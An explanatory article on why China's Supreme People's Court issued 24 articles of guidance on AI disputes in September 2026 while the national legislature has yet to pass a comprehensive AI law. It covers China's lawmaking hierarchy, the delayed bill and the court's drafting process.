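# Why China's Supreme People's Court issued rules for AI disputes without a national AI law

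## What did China's top court issue, and where does it sit in Chinese law?

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, published 24 articles on how Chinese courts should decide disputes involving artificial intelligence. The document is titled "Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law" (the Opinions) and numbered Fafa [2026] No. 10. The articles cover matters such as cloned voices, false statements by chatbots, accidents with self-driving cars and the training of AI models on personal information. They took effect the same day, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the SPC's newspaper, People's Court Daily.

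In Chinese official usage, opinions (*yijian*) are general guidance from a higher body to the bodies below it. In English and American courts, by contrast, an opinion is a judge's reasons for deciding one case. The Opinions do not arise from a case, and their preamble says they are meant to guide people's courts at every level. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classes them as a judicial policy document. That makes them neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, the kind of Supreme People's Court document that has legal force and that judges can cite as the basis of a judgment. The court's 2022 opinions on a similar-sounding subject, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*, are a separate document that covers the courts' own use of AI and forbids it to replace judges' decisions.

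The SPC calls the new text the first set of adjudication rules on AI from a national supreme judicial body. The Chinese phrase could mean the first in the world or only the first in China. Global Times' *China’s top court sets rules for AI face-swapping and voice cloning cases* (2026) makes the narrower claim that these are the top court's first rules on AI disputes.

### What the 24 articles cover

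The text has five parts. The layout below follows the official release, the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

| Part | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1–2 | Guiding ideology and basic principles |
| Two | 3–11 | Torts, meaning civil wrongs for which a victim can claim a remedy |
| Three | 12–16 | Intellectual property |
| Four | 17–20 | Court procedure, evidence and crime |
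| Five | 21–24 | Working arrangements for the courts |

Articles 1 and 2 set out general principles, and nobody could win a lawsuit on them alone. Article 1 is political. Under it, courts should follow Xi Jinping Thought in their work on AI and give equal weight to development and security. Article 2 has three principles, roughly putting people first, supporting innovation and maintaining a minimum level of safety. More specifically, courts should take an "inclusive and prudent" attitude when they balance individual rights against the growth of the industry, and should help create conditions that tolerate failure. When they divide responsibility among developers, providers and users, they should distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones and open-source models from closed ones. The stated reason is that these models differ in how they work, how far their risks spread and how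 much control anyone has over them.

Part Two is the longest. Under Article 3, a person is liable for harm only if at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Article 4 covers digital doubles of living and dead people. Article 5 covers people who use AI to piece together someone's private details from public traces, Article 6 covers training models on personal information, and Article 7 covers companies whose generative AI services produce harmful content. Article 8 adapts an existing type of injunction to AI. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) gives the example of someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. That person may ask a court for an order at once if the damage would be hard to repair later. The rest of the part covers consumers (algorithms that quote different customers different prices without good reason, fake celebrities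 who sell goods), defects in AI products, and road accidents involving self-driving cars or cars with driver assistance.

The five articles of Part Three cover infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts and the use of data. Part Four covers how judges should establish technical facts and examine evidence, and what happens to a party who uses AI to fabricate evidence. Article 20, on crimes committed with AI, was a late addition. People's Court Daily reports that the SPC's adjudication committee, its most senior internal body, asked for a clearer stance on crime when it reviewed the draft. The document is still mainly a guide to civil disputes.

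Part Five is the most administrative part and contains the least law. Courts are to try mediation early, with help from industry regulators and outside experts. They are to move cases up to a higher court when the cases involve major interests, could establish a rule, or need a uniform reading of the law. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) describes these transfers and the People's Court Case Database, the SPC's collection of vetted reference cases, as two ways to achieve similar judgments in similar disputes.

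The preamble shows where the SPC finds its law. It lists eight statutes:

- the Civil Code
- the Cybersecurity Law
- the Data Security Law
- the Copyright Law
- the Anti-Unfair Competition Law
- the Consumer Rights Protection Law
- the Personal Information Protection Law
- the Civil Procedure Law

The list of eight laws ends with "and other relevant laws", and Article 3, for instance, also refers to the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law. None of the eight is devoted to AI, and several were first passed decades before the AI systems the SPC now applies them to.

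### Who makes law in China

Legislative power belongs to the National People's Congress (NPC), which meets in full session about once a year, and to its Standing Committee, the permanent body that passes most statutes in between. The NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) divides the work between them. A headline on a specialist website, NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), calls that law the "statutory constitution" of Chinese lawmaking. Under Article 10, the full NPC makes the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions, and the Standing Committee makes the others. The preamble of the Opinions lists laws of both kinds. The full NPC passed the Civil Code and the Civil Procedure Law, and the Standing Committee passed the other six.

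The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Individual ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations. Each level must conform to the ones above it, and all must conform to the Constitution. (Provinces and many cities also make local regulations, which rank below statutes and State Council regulations.) Most of the binding rules China already had specifically on AI are departmental rules, and most come from one regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Zhao describes them as administrative requirements for companies to register algorithms, carry out security assessments, police content and label what AI has produced. Rules of this kind set out a company's duties to the regulator, but not whether a person whose voice has been cloned can win damages in court, or from whom.

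Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves certain subjects for statute, including crimes and their punishments, the "basic civil system" and the litigation system. The NPC or its Standing Committee can authorise the State Council to regulate part of a reserved subject before a statute exists, normally for no more than five years, but Article 12 rules this out for crime and the judicial system. A ministry therefore could not have written a new law of liability for AI on its own authority, and could not have changed how courts conduct trials.

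The SPC has no place in this hierarchy. Its authority comes from a separate statute, the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of People's Courts of the People's Republic of China* (2018). Article 18 allows the SPC to interpret the law where questions arise from applying it in trials, and to release "guiding cases", which are model judgments for other courts. Article 10 requires it to oversee the judicial work of all lower courts, and Article 9 makes it answerable to the NPC and the Standing Committee. So the SPC is subordinate to the legislature and may not add to the statutes, but it has wide discretion to interpret them for use in trials. A formal judicial interpretation needs the approval of a full meeting of the adjudication committee, which consists of the SPC's president, vice-presidents and senior judges. People's Court Daily reports that the committee also reviewed the draft Opinions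 article by article, though one committee member called them a "normative document", a looser category.

### Why a court issues general guidance

China has four levels of courts. China Daily's *The national court organizations* lists them: grassroots courts, which the Organic Law calls primary courts, in counties, urban districts and smaller cities; intermediate courts in prefectures and larger cities; high courts in the provinces; and the SPC at the top. China also has special courts, such as those for maritime, financial and intellectual property cases.

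Most lawsuits start in primary courts, which hear cases at first instance under Article 25 of the Organic Law unless a statute sends them elsewhere. Chinese procedure allows one appeal, so these cases ordinarily end at the intermediate court above. The SPC hears appeals from high courts, reopens some finished cases and reviews death sentences. A dispute between an individual and an app company over a cloned voice would not normally reach it.

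This would matter less in a common-law country such as the United States or England, where one ruling from the top court would settle the legal question because every court below has to follow it. Chinese judgments do not have that effect. The National Law Review, writing about a set of AI cases in September 2025, explains that codified statutes are the primary source of law in China and that even officially selected "typical cases" guide other courts without binding them.

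In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court, a court for online disputes, decided what Xinhua calls China's first case on infringement by an AI-generated voice. It held that using AI to recreate a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. A judge in another province could find the ruling persuasive, but could also decide the other way. The Beijing Internet Court published eight of its AI cases as examples in September 2025, but the National Law Review cautioned that such cases may have limited authority unless the SPC has selected them, as it had with two of the eight. Zhao notes that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes in AI disputes more generally.

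General guidance from the SPC plays the role that precedent plays elsewhere. The court gathers questions that keep coming before judges, decides how they should read the statutes, and sends the answer to all courts at once, without waiting for a suitable appeal. It has done this in many fields, so this type of document is not unusual. Under Article 4 of the Opinions, if someone uses a person's voice as training material without consent and generates a recognisable imitation, courts nationwide should support the claim of the person whose voice was used, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Beijing Internet Court had already taken much the same position in one case.

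The Supreme People's Court (SPC) usually issues guidance after a statute on the subject exists, but it issued the Opinions without one. The court acknowledges in its release that China has no dedicated AI law, and describes its approach as making full use of existing laws. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), law professor Sun Haoliang likewise finds that the Opinions adapt older institutions to new situations rather than create a separate body of rules. But they address major questions about who pays when an AI system causes harm, what evidence courts may accept, and when misusing AI is a crime. These questions border on matters that the Legislation Law reserves for statute. The SPC cannot legislate, but Articles 17 and 29 of that law allow it to submit bills to the NPC and its Standing Committee, so it could have asked for legislation instead of writing national rules itself.

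## Why does China still have no comprehensive AI law?

The Chinese government put an AI law on its agenda in 2023. As of early December 2026, the NPC Standing Committee had not taken up a bill, and officials were still promising to speed up the work. Officials have not publicly explained the delay. The best available evidence for the reason comes from the annual legislative plans and from Chinese legal scholars, some of whom have written draft laws.

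### From a named bill to a general aim

The State Council drafts many of the bills that the Standing Committee later passes, and it publishes a plan of this work each year. Its 2023 plan listed 17 bills that it intended to submit to the Standing Committee, each with a named drafter, and more than 30 others that it was only preparing to submit. The draft AI law was in the second group.

Some of the press missed the difference. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), from the Chinese business news group Caixin, was closer to the text and reported a plan to prepare a draft for review.

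The State Council listed an AI law again in its 2024 plan. Its 2025 plan dropped the title and referred more loosely to legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The AI law had only ever been a preparatory project, so this change did not withdraw a scheduled bill. The looser wording left lawmakers free to pass one large statute or amend several existing ones.

NPC delegates kept asking for a law too. They submitted 268 legislative bills at the 2025 session, and the NPC's special committees reported on them at the end of the year. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a newsletter by Changhao at NPC Observer, mentions the AI law among recurring proposals on which the committees had no meaningful news. It also describes how regulators put off a similar request, for a law on the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other aircraft that fly below 1,000 metres.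 The regulators agreed "in principle", but replied that the industry was only now leaving its exploratory stage and that no mature foreign experience existed. They preferred to meet urgent needs with lower-level regulations and other tools. The committee agreed and recommended more research.

### Drafts from the universities

Scholars have meanwhile written several complete drafts, none of which has official standing. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced one in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). In March 2024, seven experts from six universities and a telecommunications research academy published another, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024), which is only a proposal despite its title.

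It would have settled several questions that existing statutes leave open. A person whose interests an AI product may significantly affect could demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have it made again with human participation. Developers could train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that the use differed from the material's original purpose, did not affect its normal use, did no unreasonable harm to the owner, and carried a conspicuous note of the source. A legislature can create such an exception outright, whereas a court has to find a basis for it in the Copyright Law.

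In October 2026, about a month after the Opinions, Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published a draft AI law that covers some of the same disputes. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) gives three examples: a company that trains a model on an illustrator's work without permission, a provider whose language model gives wrong answers, and a person who needs evidence against the makers of a face-swapped video.

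### What a place on the plan means

The Standing Committee has its own annual plan, which matters more than the State Council's because it schedules the legislature's own work. The Council of Chairpersons, the leadership group that prepares the Standing Committee's business, approves the plan in two steps. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) reports that the 2023 plan was preliminarily approved in December, finalized in April and published in May. The 2026 plan followed the same calendar and sorts its projects as follows.

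| Listing | Number | What the Standing Committee undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Continued review | 15 bills | To return to bills already under review |
| First review | 19 bills | To take up new bills during the year |
| Preparatory projects | 22 named laws and four broad fields, including AI | Nothing definite: research and drafting go ahead, with review "as circumstances allow" |

AI is therefore outside the 34 bills scheduled for review, and its entry in the preparatory group is weaker than most others. It is listed only as a field for possible "legislative projects", alongside taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse, whereas the telecommunications law and the pharmacists law, for example, are listed under their own titles. The plan calls for research and drafting to proceed, but assigns the work to unnamed "relevant parties".

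A preparatory listing can lead to a law, but some projects stay at that stage for years. The State Council's 2023 preparatory list included a national development planning law, which had passed by spring 2026, and a healthcare security law, which was then under review. The telecommunications, pharmacists and consumption tax laws were on the same list and were still preparatory projects in 2026. Bills that the State Council plans to submit within the year can also take a long time. It planned to submit a social assistance law in 2023, and the Standing Committee was still reviewing it three years later.

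The annual plan is also less rigid than the table suggests. It allows the Standing Committee to schedule other bills when the Communist Party leadership's decisions require them, including bills for "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. An AI law would fit that description. The five-year legislative plan that runs to 2028 also needed the central leadership's approval, and it ranks projects in descending order of priority, or "ripeness", according to NPC Observer (2023). The leadership could therefore move an AI law forward quickly, regardless of the annual plan.

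### Promises without a date

Several senior officials spoke about an AI law in 2026, in differing terms. In March, Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee, told the full NPC that the legislature would "formulate" a financial law and "revise" the Road Traffic Safety Law. On AI, MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) records only a promise to step up research.

The two annual legislative plans came out together on 11 May. The State Council's plan was more ambitious on AI. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council intended to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, along with narrower rules on data, computing power and algorithms. An English summary of both plans by the official news agency Xinhua, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), did not mention AI.

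The two plans do not contradict each other. Ministries can write a bill faster without the legislature setting aside time to review it. Later statements came from the government side as well:

- On 27 May Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, promised to speed up research on a comprehensive AI law and to advance it. The state broadcaster's report, China Central Television's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026), puts the low-altitude economy law in the same sentence.
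- On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, went further and promised to speed up the legislative process for "the AI law", as Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported.
- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the same commission, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, drawing on a systematic review of China's experience in governing AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

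None of the three gave a date. The planning commission is influential and sometimes drafts bills itself (the 2023 plan assigned the Energy Law jointly to it and the energy regulator), but it does not control the Standing Committee's agenda.

Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended a session at which it adopted three new laws and a revised Water Law, all of which had been on its lists for review that year. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that lawmakers also ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. They had not yet considered a domestic AI law.

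The next sign of whether lawmakers are moving toward an AI law will be the 2027 legislative plan, which was not public in early December 2026. On the usual calendar, the Council of Chairpersons would give it preliminary approval later that month and publish it in the spring. Moving AI to the list for first review would be firmer evidence than any of the promises. A vote could still be some way off, because the Legislation Law ordinarily requires three reviews at separate sessions.

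### Why some want to wait

The best-documented reason for waiting is a preference for narrow rules. At the May briefing, Wu praised what Chinese officials call "small, fast and nimble" lawmaking, in which a short measure deals with one problem. Wu was describing the State Council's work in general, though, and did not say this was why China has no comprehensive AI law.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, did apply the idea to AI in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. He described China's path as separate rules for separate fields first, and a unified law when conditions are ripe. He thinks the narrow rules have worked, for example against the misuse of facial recognition. AI is also used in such different industries that a single law might contain little except general principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments can show what a national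 law should contain.

Under Zhi's test for ripeness, lawmakers need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing rules and regulation are working. These are sensible things to know before writing a law, but he does not say how much understanding is enough. As long as the technology keeps changing, someone could always argue that lawmakers do not yet understand it well enough.

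In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in Procuratorate Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, several interviewed experts raised a more general form of this difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can intervene fairly easily but cannot foresee the risks. Once the risks are clear, the technology has spread and is much harder to regulate. The dilemma explains why timing is hard, but it is not a reason to wait, since delay makes regulation more difficult.

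The Zhejiang draft needed more work within weeks of its first version. On 7 November, the university released a second version with detailed rules for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gives the example of a food order in a Cover News report translated by Cowhig (2026). A user who asks an agent to compare prices at two restaurants has not authorised it to order or pay, so the agent would need new authorisation before going beyond the comparison. Scholars can issue a new version in weeks, but the NPC would have to amend a statute to make similar changes.

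Other scholars doubt that a single statute is the right form. Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Procuratorate Daily that China should as far as possible pursue its aims for AI by enacting, amending, repealing and interpreting rules within existing branches of law. Lawmakers would identify a problem, revise the rule, see how it worked and revise again. Liu Yanhong of China University of Political Science and Law likewise thinks a single law does not suit an industry growing this fast. But she rejects purely scattered legislation, because it cannot deal with AI's risks systematically, and wants a coordinated model between the two.

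Concern about burdening companies probably plays a part, though the evidence is indirect. Officials have consistently presented the law as a means of "healthy development", and at the July briefing Jiang compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. This suggests that the government does not want a statute to slow the industry down, but neither Jiang nor Wu gave that as a reason for delay. Companies' own complaints do not clearly favour waiting. Scholars who spoke to Caixin about the Zhejiang draft said that firms object to duplicate compliance work, too many procedures to complete in advance, and heavy burdens on small businesses. Firms already have these complaints without an AI law, and a well-designed statute could merge some of the requirements. The scholars said the Zhejiang draft offers ways to ease these burdens.

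### Why others want a law soon

One argument for a statute is that the existing AI rules, mostly issued by government departments, rank too low in the legal hierarchy. For example, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to respect intellectual property when they train models. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that a judge may consider the measures when assessing how careful a company should have been, but cannot rely on them directly to decide whether it infringed copyright. Zeng said the Copyright Law could provide the basis for that decision, but it has no article specifically on training.

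Although Zhi argues for patience, he shares part of this concern. He wants lawmakers to raise the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal rank at a suitable time, so that they carry more authority and regulators can enforce them better. He lists this among his priorities for the next three to five years, which suggests he does not consider it an emergency.

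Lawmaking in China has also traditionally followed the boundaries between ministries and industries, while a single AI system can raise questions of privacy, discrimination and national security at once. Procuratorate Daily warns that this can leave gaps in governance. In the Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, proposes that the law concentrate on a framework setting out which social values everyone in the industry must consider, who decides each type of question and by what procedure. Such a law might not go out of date so quickly, because it would not need to describe the technology in detail. It would also leave many disputes over harm to other rules.

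Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads the Sichuan Lawyers Association, supports a comprehensive law in the long run and tougher legal liability for those who develop and control AI, but he asked the 2026 NPC session only for "steady" progress. He and Zhi both expect a comprehensive statute eventually, so the disagreement is mainly about which problems can wait for it.

Liability is the strongest candidate for a problem that cannot wait. Zhi lists the division of responsibility among developers, providers and users as one of the gaps to fill now. Experts and local officials interviewed for *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the state news magazine Outlook Weekly, made a similar request. They want national law to establish first that AI has no legal personality, so that people always bear the responsibility, and then to divide that responsibility among the company that provides a service, the business that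 deploys it and the user. They point out that AI has already harmed people's interests and that it is unsettled who should be held responsible.

Provinces and cities are drawing up their own AI regulations without waiting for the NPC. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted theirs in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. By October 2026, draft regulations in Jiangsu province and in Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached first review, and Guangzhou's was about to have its third. The new drafts still have "promotion" in their titles but contain firmer duties. Jiangsu's, for instance, would let people affected by an algorithm's decision in fields such as healthcare or finance demand an easily understood explanation. Zhang Linghan, who helped draft the 2024 proposal, told Outlook Weekly that the local rules serve as trials for national ones.

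Local governments can use their own rules to test ways to regulate companies, but they cannot settle who pays for harm across the country. A Jiangsu regulation does not apply in Sichuan, and neither provinces nor ministries can write new liability law. Until the NPC or its Standing Committee acts, judges have to decide liability under the Civil Code and other existing general statutes.

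## Why did the court act before the legislature?

The SPC has publicly explained why it acted, but its explanation accounts for its method better than its timing. At the press conference launching the Opinions, SPC vice-president Tao Kaiyuan gave four considerations behind them. The first was to carry out the Communist Party leadership's decisions on AI. The second was to follow legislators' intent and apply the law uniformly. Under this point, the official release gives the lack of an AI law as the reason for relying on existing statutes. The other two were to balance development with security and to focus on problems that worry the public.

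Global Times, citing the Party newspaper People's Daily, reported that the SPC introduced the rules because new legal issues were emerging and China had not yet enacted a dedicated law. The lack of a law doesn't explain the timing, since China had no AI law in 2023 or 2024 either. That the SPC started work in 2025 and finished in 2026 has more to do with the cases reaching the courts and what the Party leadership was asking for.

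### Courts must decide the cases they receive

The legislature can wait to pass a national AI law, but Chinese courts must decide AI disputes in the meantime. Under the Civil Procedure Law, a court must accept a lawsuit that meets the conditions for filing, and it normally has six months to finish a first-instance trial under the ordinary procedure. The Civil Code requires judges to apply the law and allows them to turn to custom where the law has no provision.

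In February 2023 a man surnamed Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman, and posted it online. A woman surnamed Liu used the picture to illustrate her poem and removed the watermark that credited him. Li sued, and the Beijing Internet Court accepted the case in May. It held its first public hearing on 24 August, nine days after the regulators' interim measures on generative AI took effect. Those measures did not settle who owned such a picture. According to People's Court Daily's *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者”* (2026), the judges read up on the technology and invited technicians to explain it to them. They then ruled for Li under the Copyright Law. Three years later, the SPC still left the question open.

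The same court later decided cases about a virtual human character, a cloned voice and face-swapped videos. Law professor Sun Haoliang notes in Legal Daily that courts have had to resolve many such new disputes using the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. By the time the SPC wrote its rules, the courts were in practice already making law on AI through individual judgments.

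### How many AI disputes are there?

The SPC's regular statistics have no category for AI disputes. Claims that these disputes are increasing rest mostly on statements by judges and officials, who have given few figures.

The best evidence that AI cases are increasing comes from the Beijing Internet Court, which handles many of them. In September 2025 its vice-president, Zhao Changxin, said that AI cases had been "growing rapidly" and had spread from the internet sector to culture, entertainment, finance and advertising (Cao, 2025, *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing*). A year later, Beijing Daily's *北京互联网法院* (2026) again described the growth as marked. One specialised court in the capital may not be typical of the country, but People's Court Daily also wrote in September 2026 that infringement disputes from the use of AI were increasing.

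It is easy to mistake two other official figures for counts of AI disputes:

- Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and data transactions in 2025, up 25.6% from the year before, as Cao (2026), in *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*, reported. That implies about 720 in 2024. Two companies can fight over a dataset without any AI being involved, and a case about a cloned voice would probably not be in this count.
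- Prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases of data security breaches "in fields such as artificial intelligence and e-commerce", according to Dang (2026), in *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*. These are criminal defendants, and the figure does not show how many of the cases involved AI.

Even the 908 data disputes are few by Chinese standards. Courts nationwide accepted 37.486 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than in 2024, according to the SPC's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The national totals for January to September 2026 do not show a surge in AI litigation either. China Central Television's *最高法：2026年前三季度受理各类案件3271.25万件* (2026) reports that civil and commercial cases fell by 0.94% to 20.95 million, and first-instance civil cases on intellectual property fell by 15.41% to 383,500. AI disputes could still have risen sharply within these totals, because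 they fall under many headings, from privacy to road accidents. But the number of AI cases is unlikely to have forced the SPC to act.

The novelty of the cases is a more convincing reason. During the NPC session in March 2026, Zhou Jiahai, head of the SPC's research office, told the media that AI was increasingly being used to spread false information and deepfakes, and that in such cases the facts were hard to establish, the chain of responsibility was long and the boundaries of the law were unclear. The clearest sign that lower courts wanted help is probably the questions judges sent to the Court Answers Platform, an internal system on which they ask higher courts about points of law. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters of the Opinions worked through the AI questions asked most often there. The newspaper does not give a total, but there were evidently enough questions to sort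 by frequency.

The evidence of inconsistent judgments is limited. Zhao, the lawyer quoted earlier, mentions differing outcomes, and People's Court Daily contrasts two well-known cases about false statements by AI. The provider won in one and lost in the other. The results may differ because the facts did, so the two cases do not prove that judges disagreed about the law, but they do show why a company or a victim would have found it hard to predict a ruling. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, also complained in Guangming Daily's *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that AI disputes had surged without clear rules for judging them, and that victims often struggled to defend their rights or hold anyone responsible.

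The SPC could also make rulings more consistent by sending difficult cases to fewer courts. In November 2025 it gave China's internet courts jurisdiction over new and complex online cases about data ownership, personal information, virtual property and unfair competition. This should help judges build expertise, and many AI disputes will fall within those categories. It doesn't help with self-driving car crashes, which ordinary courts would still hear.

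### What the Party leadership had asked for

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking group, that China should speed up work on laws, regulations, policies, technical standards and ethical guidelines for AI. He also wanted systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. The SPC quoted these remarks in its release as part of the background to the Opinions.

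The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and which the NPC approved in March 2026, is more specific. It repeats the call for better laws and policies on AI and adds that China should explore two kinds of rules:

- rules on who owns the rights in what AI generates
- rules on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users

The second is close to the main subject of the Opinions. The Opinions omit the first because the drafters left out issues they could not agree on. So the SPC cited the plan as a mandate but carried out only part of it.

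Unlike Xi's remarks and the plan, China's annual plans for strengthening intellectual property specifically assign some of the work to the courts, as Susan Finder, a scholar who has long followed the court, points out in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document* (2026). A group of ministries and other central bodies, including the SPC, agrees on these plans each year. The 2025 and 2026 plans both call for better intellectual property rules for fields such as big data, AI and blockchain, and name the SPC among six bodies responsible. According to Finder, the SPC commits to such targets through negotiation with the other members. This task covers only intellectual property, while most of the Opinions' longest part is about other kinds of harm.

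The order of events also limits how much the political documents can explain. The SPC set up its drafting group in 2025, so neither the Five-Year Plan nor Xi's speech at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which the SPC also quoted, can have been the original prompt. Xi's April 2025 remarks may have been, but the SPC has not published the month in which the group started. The mandate certainly made the project politically safe. A court that writes national rules on a subject the legislature has not yet dealt with could appear to be overstepping, and the SPC could answer that the leadership had asked for rules.

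The legislature had received the same request, but a statute must go through the Standing Committee's planning and repeated reviews. To issue its rules, the SPC needed only a draft and the approval of its own adjudication committee.

### How the SPC wrote the Opinions

Finder attributes the court's decision to draft the rules to guidance from Xi and the growing number of AI cases in the absence of comprehensive legislation. The research office led the drafting group, with a large contribution from the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property. The research office was a natural choice because the subject was wider than intellectual property. Finder infers who led the group from the people who appeared at the September press conference and those named as authors on an official commentary on the text.

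According to People's Court Daily, the group began by studying existing policies and laws on AI. It went through the questions on the Court Answers Platform and the AI rulings in the People's Court Case Database, and followed legislation and court practice abroad. It then asked local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments for their views.

The SPC did not ask the general public to comment on the Opinions. Finder describes this as normal for policy documents of this type. For a bill, by contrast, the Standing Committee ordinarily publishes the draft and accepts comments from anyone for at least 30 days. AI companies could make their case on the Opinions through industry representatives, but people whose faces or voices had been copied had no comparable opportunity.

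Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, said in China Central Television's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the most contested point in the drafting was the fear that rules would hold back technology and business. He thought the SPC struck a good balance, for example by making liability depend on fault and by treating open-source developers leniently. He did not say who had raised the fear, and his account does not show that companies wrote the rules. Unlike with a bill, the public cannot compare successive drafts of the rules, so it is hard to tell which arguments changed the text.

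Finder surmises that the government side included the Party's propaganda department and its cyberspace commission, the industry ministry, the market regulator and the intellectual property agency, because these are the other bodies responsible for AI under the annual intellectual property plan. She also surmises that the SPC consulted the Legislative Affairs Commission, which does legal drafting and research for the NPC Standing Committee. If it did, the legislature's own experts knew that the court was acting first.

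The NPC would have known about the project because the SPC announced it months in advance. On 9 March 2026 Zhang Jun presented the court's work report to the NPC. Dang reported that he told delegates that courts had handled AI cases properly and had understood the "margin for error" that innovation needs. Two days later, MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported that the court was drafting opinions on AI disputes, citing Li Jian, chief judge of the Third Civil Division. Li also promised that the SPC would proceed cautiously and case by case, publishing representative cases and drawing rules from them.

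The SPC uses both general rules and individual cases, but Zhang has preferred cases. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases* recounts that soon after taking office, he made it his policy to respond to new problems through selected cases, because interpretations and other general documents take longer to prepare. Selected cases would therefore have been faster than the Opinions, but the Opinions were faster than a formal judicial interpretation, and Finder gives that as a reason for choosing this form.

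On 20 April, at a press conference for the country's annual intellectual property week, senior judges confirmed that the court was working on the document. They said it was meant to promote the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. Neither this announcement nor the earlier one led to a public draft.

The drafting group revised the text several times and sent it to the adjudication committee before publication. The committee broadly approved but asked for changes. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters responded in several places:

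- They extended Article 4 to people who have died, after public debate about using AI to "resurrect" the dead.
- They added Article 20, on crimes committed with AI, which Finder points out creates no new crime.
- They strengthened Article 17, so that courts "should" guide the parties in proving disputed facts and should call on technical experts where a case requires them.
- They reorganised the provisions on evidence.

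These changes mostly made the text firmer. Committee members also spoke more sharply about companies than the SPC had in March. They wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of AI developers and providers, and said that companies could not make money from AI without bearing responsibility for it. But the committee changed the draft's balance only somewhat, since the final text still does plenty to reassure industry, including calling for tolerance of failure in Article 2.

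The rules took about eight to twenty months from the creation of the drafting group to publication, depending on when in 2025 the work began. When the rules came out, an AI law had been on the government's agenda for three years.

Finder also surmises that the SPC released the Opinions on 7 September to coincide with Xi's official visit to the United States, where AI regulation was among the topics for discussion, though she notes that no official commentary said so. This is plausible, since the court presented the document as a Chinese contribution to the global governance of AI. But the drafting was well under way by March, so diplomacy could at most explain the choice of date, not why the court, rather than the NPC, produced the first national rules on AI disputes.

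### The facial recognition rules of 2021

The SPC had acted before the legislature on a similar subject five years earlier. On 28 July 2021 it published rules on civil cases about facial recognition, which took effect on 1 August. The Standing Committee passed the Personal Information Protection Law, China's first comprehensive privacy statute, on 20 August.

The court had faced a similar situation with facial recognition. Shops, apps and housing compounds were scanning people's faces, the people scanned were objecting, and China had no dedicated privacy law. The court relied mainly on the Civil Code, which had taken effect in January 2021, and on older statutes on cybersecurity, consumers and online commerce. The Civil Code already treated biometric information as personal information and generally required consent to process it. The court derived concrete rules from this. For example, a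 property manager could not make a face scan the only way for residents to enter their compound if a resident objected and asked for a reasonable alternative.

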